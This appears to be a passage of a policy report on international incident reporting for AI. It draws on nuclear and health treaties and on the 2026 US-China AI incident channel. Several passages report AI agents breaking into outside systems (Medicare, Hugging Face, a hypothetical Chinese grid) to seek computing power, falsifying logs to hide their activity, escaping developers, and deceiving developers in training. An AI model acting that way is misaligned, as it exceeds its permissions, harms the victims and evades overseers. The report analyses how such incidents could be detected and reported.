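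The 24-hour limit begins once the government has assessed the event, and the regulations expect it to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A government that obeys both rules can therefore take three days to report an event after national officials learn of it. The news may also be delayed before it reaches them. One epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* had investigated cholera in a town that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourism.

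Under the fourth question, a government has a stronger duty to report when it expects trade restrictions, which are also its main reason to stay silent.

The most important change lets the WHO act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, messages from doctors or information from other governments. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. The change raises *k* because the WHO no longer has to wait for an official notice. The regulations also lower *C* a little because the WHO generally keeps government reports confidential until the event becomes an international emergency or meets another condition for release.

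Unofficial reports were already valuable before the revision. A Canadian system called GPHIN scans online news for signs of disease. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* reports that GPHIN was first to pick up 56 percent of the 578 outbreaks the WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. GPHIN also flagged an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong province on November 27, 2002, more than three months before the WHO announced the SARS outbreak.

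### Whether reporting became faster

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) covers the outbreaks in the WHO's public bulletins from 1996 to 2009. It estimates when each one began, when someone discovered it, and when the public first heard of it. Discovery became about 7.3 percent faster each year and public communication about 6.2 percent faster. Of the WHO's six regions, only the Western Pacific, which includes China, had a statistically significant improvement in discovery.

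Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data by five years, to 347 outbreaks.

| Outbreaks | Median days to discovery | Median days until public |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 |

The longer series had smaller yearly gains, of 5.5 percent for discovery and 2.5 percent for communication. Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after the new regulations took effect. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was 84 percent more likely to be discovered on any given day. An outbreak not yet made public was only 18 percent more likely to be announced on any given day, and that difference could be due to chance.

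The regulations may not even have caused the faster discovery. When Kluberg and colleagues moved the dividing line to other years, the largest difference appeared at June 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. The spread of the internet and the shock of SARS are plausible explanations.

The figures for the least democratic countries show early discovery and late publication, which looks like concealment. However, Kluberg and colleagues found no clear trend across all four groups, and the groups differ in region and wealth. Both studies also leave out any outbreak that a government hid successfully, since it would never have appeared in a WHO bulletin.

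In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop tested whether governments deliberately delay reporting outbreaks. She analyzed how quickly countries reported them between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that delays result from unwillingness to report as well as from poor surveillance. Better laboratories alone may therefore not be enough to prevent delays.

### Why governments still fear reporting

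Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, attributes governments' reluctance to report outbreaks to the fact that other countries cannot credibly promise not to overreact. Every country would gain if all reported quickly and none overreacted, but a government with an outbreak knows that others may close their borders if it reports.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions because they would not stop the virus. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, counts 47 states that imposed such restrictions anyway, and argues that governments used them as political cover at home. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government protested that these countries were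 punishing it for good science.

Meningitis reporting provides a test of the rule for both drawbacks and benefits. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and reporting fell. After another large outbreak in 1996, countries that reported could get vaccines through a new international scheme, and more of the countries that had not been reporting began to. Both shifts fit the rule's prediction, though other things also changed over those years.

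Prompt reporting helps little if the recipient does not act on it. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* cites later reviews suggesting that better preparation and a faster, coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

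### COVID-19 and the amendments of 2024

The system for unofficial reports worked at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day, the WHO asked the Chinese government to verify it. The WHO received information on January 3, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but no sequence was public until January 11, when a team in Shanghai released one without official permission.

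An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members reported in May 2021 that the alert system was too slow. It judged that the WHO could have declared an emergency on January 22, 2020, eight days before it did, and that many governments then wasted February. These findings suggest that one government's secrecy was not the only cause of the slow response.

The case also shows that *k* can differ between facts. Doctors' messages and local notices made it almost impossible to hide that people in Wuhan were ill. The genome and the evidence of how the virus spread were easier to withhold, and other countries needed both to prepare.

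The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to visit outbreak sites at short notice. Its members granted neither power when they amended the regulations in June 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out what they did agree:

- The WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert.
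- If a country refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knows. The old text said "may".
- A country "should" keep the WHO informed about events it cannot yet classify, where the old text again said "may".
- The WHO has to work toward fair access to vaccines and other medical products in an emergency, which could make reporting more rewarding.
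- A new committee of member states supports the regulations in a "non-punitive" manner.

The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025, but not for every country. The United States and a few others formally rejected them, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. South Centre (2025), a research organization of developing countries, calls the rejection misguided. The United States had also given notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO a year later. The home government of most leading AI developers has thus moved away from the main international system for reporting outbreaks, even though that system cannot punish it.

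### What an AI agreement could borrow

Much of what these treaties require would suit AI incidents. As in the nuclear convention, a first notice could contain only what the sender knows at the time, with updates to follow. If there had been a list of contact points staffed day and night, OpenAI would not have had to send its warning about the Medicare break-in to an address for tip-offs. The convention's wording on private operators would also make a government responsible for reporting its companies' accidents.

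A short test could replace long legal definitions of an incident. A hypothetical test might have four questions: Did an AI agent enter a system without permission? Is the developer unable to fully explain why? Is the system in another country? Does the same model run elsewhere? Two "yes" answers would require a notice. This test would cover the Medicare break-in, which probably fell outside existing reporting laws, but it would also cover many trivial cases. The health regulations partly address that problem by letting a government consult the WHO about an unclear event without making a formal notification.

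The WHO's power to act on unofficial reports may be the most useful feature of these treaties to copy. The OECD's monitor already gathers news of AI incidents, but the OECD cannot oblige a government to verify them. An AI body with the WHO's powers could take a report from a researcher or a victim and ask the developer's home government for an answer within a day. The government might still deny the incident, as Russia did in 2017, but it would risk losing more trust if evidence emerged later.

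Help would probably be a weaker incentive to report AI incidents than it is to report disease. Poor countries report meningitis partly to get vaccines, while the United States and China have most of the world's AI expertise and need little help from other countries. But they might value a victim's network logs, which could show what an escaped agent did after it left the developer's computers.

### Where the comparison fails

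An accident inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it, whereas Chernobyl's fallout set off alarms in Sweden and sick people in Wuhan went to hospitals. If a model deceives its developer during training and the developer stops it, no foreign instrument will detect it. With the invented numbers above and a *k* of 0.1, *D* would have to exceed 80 instead of 12 to make reporting worthwhile. Few governments would accept a treaty with penalties that large.

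Other AI failures are easier to detect. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and anyone can test a model once its weights are public. The comparison with nuclear accidents and disease therefore works best for incidents that reach somebody else's computers, and worst for near misses inside a laboratory that could be early signs of something more serious.

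AI companies also hold the first evidence, so the developer and then its government each weigh their own *B*, *C*, *D* and *k* before another state hears anything. Private companies run nuclear plants too, so this difference is partly one of degree. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power admitted that it had falsified safety inspection records for years, including some from its Fukushima Daiichi plant. But nuclear regulators license each plant and can send inspectors inside, while most governments have no comparable right to enter an AI laboratory. Doctors, who usually see an outbreak first, also have less to lose from reporting it than a developer has from reporting its own failure.

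AI incidents also differ from outbreaks in their speed and need for secrecy. The median outbreak in Kluberg and colleagues' data took 32 days to become public, while an AI agent can move through a network in hours. Unlike a report of measles, which does not help anybody spread the disease, a description of how an agent broke into a hospital's network could help criminals do the same. The first notice would therefore have to go to a small group of officials, with details made public only after the victim had fixed the vulnerability.

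The most important difference between rival states is that an AI intrusion can look like an attack. Swedish scientists could tell from the fallout that a reactor had failed, but a network log shows the same commands whether a stray agent or a foreign intelligence service sent them. A government that reports such an accident admits that software from its territory broke into another country's systems, and *C* may include sanctions or retaliation.

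An early notice can reduce this suspicion, because spies have little reason to announce an operation that nobody has noticed. Suppose the victim's government considers an accident and espionage equally likely, and that governments voluntarily report half of all accidents but only 5 percent of spying operations disguised as accidents. An unprompted notice would then raise the estimated chance of an accident from 50 to 91 percent. Once the victim has found the intrusion, the same message is no longer evidence of an accident, since a guilty government would send it too.

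## The emergency channel between the United States and China

Early notice of an AI accident helps most between states that would otherwise suspect an attack. The United States and China have the most capable AI agents and little trust in each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which the written agreement covers in one sentence.

### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

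Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi seemed convinced of the need for an emergency line. The summit also restored military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two explanations. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". He also said Beijing was more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most powerful systems,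 so loss of control seemed a remote problem.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the second explanation. He thinks China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal, and that its engineers follow American models closely. A frightening new model could change Chinese officials' minds if Sullivan is right. But if Remler is right, they already understood the danger in 2024 and were bargaining, so in later talks they may ask for something in return for cooperating.

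Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the results of these talks as modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude from Geneva that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

Biden and Xi did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". But their statement covers only that decision, so either military may still use AI to analyze radar data or plan targets, and it includes no means of verification. An article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dismisses a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic and instead proposes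 red lines that both sides can accept.

### The revival of 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest at first. He told the Los Angeles Times that this changed within weeks after Claude Mythos appeared, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Days before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

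Some Chinese specialists had asked for talks before Mythos appeared. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official talks to resume. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, after the Beijing summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

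On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident-alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the Americans kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Beijing accepted during Xi's visit to Washington later that week.

Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account in English.

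| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
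| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Vocabulary | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes |

The two texts are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated most of the wording together. The main difference is the term "super intelligence", which Trump uses as a new name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If a later American official read the term that way, the text would not cover an ordinary agent like the one that entered the Australian health portal. China's Foreign Ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said it "respects the US side's wording", which does not mean it has adopted the term.

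The United States and China promised to build the channel, but neither text obliges them to use it. Members of the nuclear accident convention, by contrast, promise to notify one another. The Chinese text also lists a separate agreement between the two militaries on crisis communication, to be concluded "as soon as possible". If an AI agent disrupted a military network, officials would have to decide which of the two channels to use.

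### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments want different things from the dialogue. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". An incident channel serves both aims, which may be why the governments agreed on it more easily than on anything else.

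Bessent gave a fuller account of the American plan in New York on November 10, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep humans in charge.

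Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. At a press conference the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint guardrails, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, which does not specify them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

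That would go much further than the Lima statement, because armies use AI for many decisions unrelated to nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains such an agreement. Until Beijing confirms it, the claim shows only what Washington thinks Beijing said. The word "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that an officer switches the system on.

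The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that the two sides may prefer to start with something easy.

### What a working channel must specify

To work in an emergency, the channel needs answers to five questions. The September texts and Bessent's remarks settle very little.

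| Question | What is public | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI" or "SI" incidents; Bessent spoke of serious ones | An agent enters a computer system in the other country without permission |
| Who sits at each end? | Nothing | Named duty officers, day and night, with technical staff on call |
| How fast? | Bessent spoke of rapid warnings, without a time limit | A first notice within an hour of a government learning of the incident, and a reply an hour later |
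| In what form? | Nothing | A short form in both languages, followed by technical data |
| What follows? | Nothing | Updates at fixed times, a joint review and, if there is damage, a claim for compensation |

American specialists disagree about which AI incidents would trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent copied files from a Chinese hospital without disrupting it, a notice would be required under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

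The lower threshold allows a notice to be sent before the victim has detected anything, when it is most believable. After a hospital has shut down, it is too late for that. But the lower threshold also produces more messages, and each one is an admission of failure. The two sides could divide incidents into levels, so that technical staff exchange routine messages about harmless intrusions and more senior officials handle dangerous ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

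Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An attack might come from a criminal group that neither government controls. Bessent has named the spread of cyber and biological weapons to such groups as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak. Attacks by these groups could be good cases to start with because the governments would have less to hide.

It is hard to decide who should answer the channel. The Chinese Foreign Ministry speaks for the dialogue, but other agencies deal with cyberattacks, and the military has its own lines. In the United States, the evidence usually belongs to a company. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that several competing private companies drive American AI development, so more people have to take part than in traditional arms control. Triolo thinks each government first needs a domestic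 system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, the American duty officer might learn about an incident from the Chinese.

A false message could start the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent. A capable agent that had broken into government systems might be able to forge an official notice. The two sides could guard against this by exchanging secret codes on paper in advance and keeping the link off the public internet. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, so the two sides also have to limit what a notice reveals.

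Space law offers a precedent for the last question. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada in 1978, an international convention made the launching state liable for damage, whether or not it was at fault. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars in 1981. A similar rule for AI agents would let a government pay for an accident without admitting that it had attacked anyone.

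### A worked case: agents in a power grid

Suppose an American developer is training several hundred AI agents, and some of them break into the control network of a Chinese provincial power company. They switch off two substations while looking for more computing power. Engineers restore electricity within an hour but find that the intruders are still in the network.

Beijing would find out quickly, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report larger cyber incidents within an hour. Washington might know nothing, since after Hugging Face disclosed an attack, OpenAI took four days to recognize the agents as its own. The first message would therefore probably be a question from Beijing, so the channel has to handle questions as well as notices.

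China would first suspect an attack. Each government has publicly accused the other of hacking its infrastructure, and in an article published by Tsinghua CISS, the author warns that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

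Washington's first reply should promise little. It could confirm that the US government had received the question and had told developers to stop any agents with access to outside networks, and give a time for the next message. The duty officer should not deny a US attack until someone has asked the US military and intelligence agencies, which may not want to answer. In May 1960 the American government said that a plane lost over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured its pilot, who had been spying. A false denial over the AI channel could lead China to disbelieve every later message.

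A persuasive second message would contain information that a real attacker would not want to reveal. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that China initially sees a 20 percent chance that the intrusion was an accident. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What China receives | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after an ordered attack | China's estimate that it was an accident |
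|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 100% | 95% | 21% |
| A full list of the agents' entry points, stolen passwords and hidden accounts, including some that China had not found | 80% | 10% | 68% |
| A time at which the agents will stop, followed by their stopping | 90% | 45% | 81% |

The list is the most convincing evidence because an attacker who handed it over would lose its access to the grid. Chinese engineers could also check each entry on their own computers without trusting Washington. Stopping the agents at an announced time shows that the Americans have found the right ones, but this is weaker evidence because an attacker could also call off an operation.

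The agents' original instructions and logs would be weaker evidence, since a government could forge them and the agents might already have done so. VOA, citing Reuters, notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Washington would therefore have to say how sure it was that the list was complete. If Chinese engineers later found another hidden account, they would have to decide whether the Americans had missed it or deliberately left it out.

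The list would show Chinese intelligence how an American agent breaks into a power grid, and other countries' grids may have some of the same weaknesses. American officials would want time to debate whether to share it, even while the agents were still inside the grid, so the two governments should agree in advance which technical details a sender must provide.

An estimate of 81 percent might not be enough for Beijing if people had died. Even without accepting the explanation at once, China could agree to hold back retaliation for a fixed period, such as six hours, as long as the updates kept coming and the agents stayed out. Agreeing to this would require less of China than trusting the United States.

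### The record of earlier hotlines

The best-known hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In August 1963, Washington and Moscow opened a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages reduce misunderstanding and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

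The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. When American aircraft took off to investigate, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson's claim was easy to believe because it was specific and arrived immediately, and because Soviet ships in the area could watch what the aircraft did.

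Leaders could also lie over the same link, which could reduce trust even when the technology worked. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. Carter said publicly that the answer was false and that his opinion of the Soviet Union had changed drastically.

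Besides connecting Washington and Moscow, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing, blocking and sometimes hitting each other. It required captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks, gave them signals to explain their movements, and had the two navies meet every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The yearly meetings continued even when relations collapsed after 1979, probably because naval officers on both sides wanted to avoid accidents and dealt with each other directly.

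The United States and China have had less success. In 1998 they agreed on a direct phone line between their presidents, and their defense ministries set up talks on safety at sea. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a carefully worded letter of regret.

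The two defense ministries had a secure telephone link when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but China declined the American call. Its defense ministry later said that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create the right atmosphere for dialogue. American officials think a hotline is for the moments when relations are worst. China's explanation suggests that its officials see taking a call partly as a concession, which they can withhold to show displeasure.

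China sometimes takes American calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li answered both times. The two had spoken before, and Milley was calling to offer reassurance rather than to complain.

Equipment did not cause the failure in either 2001 or 2023, so a better link for AI would not fix the problem. The two governments could instead make answering less of a political decision. They could agree that a duty officer will automatically confirm receipt of every message, and that confirming receipt is not a concession. They could also use the channel every week for minor incidents, much as the operators of the Moscow link exchanged test messages, so that the people at each end know each other before an emergency. A yearly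 review by technical staff, modeled on the naval one, would give both sides a reason to keep records and would be less visible than a summit.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two sides can manage, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has a similarly limited goal, a first conversation about how each country sees the dangers of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. Neither goal requires a working hotline, and officials could report progress on both while the five questions remain unanswered.

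### Scientists and back-channels

Scientists and former officials can discuss these questions before governments are ready to. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "Track Two" and official talks "Track One". The Tsinghua article on nuclear red lines argues that scholars and retired officers can keep communication going and build agreement that later supports official talks.

The model is the Pugwash conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy three months later. The idea was useful, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to add, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

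The International Dialogues on AI Safety have tried something similar since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own. Officials could start by requiring a notice when a system crosses one of these lines.

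The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published the consensus of an unofficial October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy and AI. Participants from both countries agreed that AI brings systemic risks that no country can address alone. They also discussed tariffs, rare earths and trade restrictions, which suggests that even unofficial experts find it hard to separate AI safety from the wider rivalry.

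Researchers at Chatham House have argued for back-channels, private contacts between people close to each government. Leaders can use these to explore a concession without announcing it. In October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The promise helped end the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington kept it secret for years. An official might similarly use a back-channel to admit that AI agents had escaped, even if the government was not yet ready to say so in public.

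The same crisis also shows how a back-channel can mislead. An American journalist, John Scali, and a Soviet intelligence officer, Alexander Feklisov, discussed a possible settlement, and the White House mistook Feklisov's remarks for an offer from Moscow, which had not authorized one. A back-channel is therefore better for exploring an idea than for sending a warning that somebody must act on within the hour, because the recipient of such a warning has to know who is speaking and on whose behalf.

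### Chips, copying and spying

The dispute over chips ended any useful discussion in Geneva, and it could do so again. Specialists disagree about whether to keep it out of safety talks or bargain over it. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls and limit the talks to exchanging technical practices. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. In the same article, Triolo argues that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder.

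Keeping an incident channel separate from the dispute over chip export controls seems the better choice. A warning about a power grid should not depend on negotiations over chip licenses, and each side gains from the channel even if the controls stay. Trading concessions on the controls makes more sense for a larger agreement that would limit what China can build. But both governments would have to keep the channel separate, and China could suspend it in response to an unrelated dispute, as it did with climate talks in August 2022 after the House speaker visited Taiwan.

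The Shenzhen meeting was an early test. Three days beforehand, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third-country data centers, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi still met Trump, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

Accusations of copying affect the channel more directly. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, that is, to train their own models on the American models' answers. The Los Angeles Times notes that the memo did not accuse Beijing of approving this. An official who believes that China will copy anything it sees will want to send as little technical detail as possible, even in a warning. But the office also claimed that copying removes a model's safeguards. If so, copied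 models endanger both countries, which is a reason to have the channel.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shortly before the summit over his relationship with Alice Huang, the head of one of Nvidia's customers, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the accusation, according to Enikos.gr's *Κανγκ Γουέι*. Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, and he told Congress in December that he had not believed she was a spy (*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026). Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, predicted that the episode would not dominate the summit or damage the leaders' relationship, and so far he seems to have been right. It may matter more in Washington, where opponents of any exchange with China can use it as a vivid example.

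Those opponents may soon have more influence. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Guo Shan, an economist at a consultancy that studies China, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. The arrangement also depends heavily on the two men who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If it ends badly, either government could easily abandon the AI channel, because neither has yet said who would answer it.

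## How international bodies obtain and protect secret information

The channel between Washington and Beijing would carry only what each government chose to say about itself. Governments also gather intelligence on each other and often keep it secret. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publishing the evidence would help other countries stop the program, but kept it to themselves.

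In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma", which arises when exposing a violation would benefit a government but also let others adapt in ways that hurt it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders to the need to go back and destroy mass graves. American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba rallied support for President Kennedy in 1962, but five months later the CIA warned in a memo that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid". Companies have similar worries. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidizing its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the commercial information that could have helped clear it.

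A government can try to avoid the dilemma by publishing its conclusion without the sensitive details. But other countries know that the accuser has an interest in the outcome, and they cannot check the claim without the details. The government can also show the details to a few close allies, but their support may not be enough. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a vote on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the support of Ghana and Estonia.

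### Telling a body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can give governments an alternative to either keeping evidence secret or making it public. The government shows its evidence to a few of the body's staff, who store it securely and compare it with other sources. The body then publishes its conclusion but leaves out whatever would expose the source.

For this to work, the body needs good security and a reputation for neutral judgment. Suppose exposing a violation is worth *B* to a government and losing the source would cost it *A*. If the body leaks with probability *l*, and its verdict brings a share *v* of the benefit of publishing the evidence, telling the body is better than silence when:

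*vB* > *lA*

With invented values of 6 for *B* and 10 for *A*, the government would lose 4 points on balance by publishing the evidence. It would gain 2.8 by telling a body with a *v* of 0.8 and an *l* of 0.2. If other countries considered the body biased and *v* fell to 0.3, the government would stay silent because telling the body would lose it 0.2, even though the body kept secrets as well as before.

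The United States helped set up and fund the international tribunal for war crimes in Yugoslavia, but at first refused to share what it knew about the role of top leaders. The tribunal then adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, including more closed hearings. American intelligence shared under these rules helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, collected new data on the intelligence that governments gave the IAEA and examined every known case of a state seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

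The finding fits Carnegie and Carson's argument, but it is hard to isolate the effect of better protection with this kind of comparison. They credit the end of the Cold War with making the agency's reforms possible, but that change could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and less eager to build bombs. The number of suspected facilities is also hard to interpret, because better intelligence should at first uncover more of them. The number should fall only once states close sites or decide not to build them.

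The main objection to secret evidence is that most members of an international body cannot check it. They have to trust the body's staff, who may be wrong or may favor the countries that supply the most intelligence. Carnegie and Carson think a body can earn this trust by confirming claims from several sources and rejecting bad ones.

Even a neutral staff cannot correct for what governments leave out. Suppose the United States has ten friends and ten rivals, and four countries in each group are cheating. American intelligence catches half of the cheats in each group but reports only the rivals. The international body receives two accurate tips about rivals and none about friends, so only rivals appear to be cheating. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) acknowledges that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy agencies and international inspectors, but concludes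 that arms control cannot be verified effectively without it.

### How the nuclear agency checks what it is told

Until 1991, the IAEA relied mainly on what its inspectors found at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War that year, it emerged that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program from the inspectors. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the agency then came to depend on information from others, most of it from open sources. It now combines several kinds of evidence, each of which can expose gaps in the others.

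A state declares its nuclear material and facilities and reports changes. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, under which they declare related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment.

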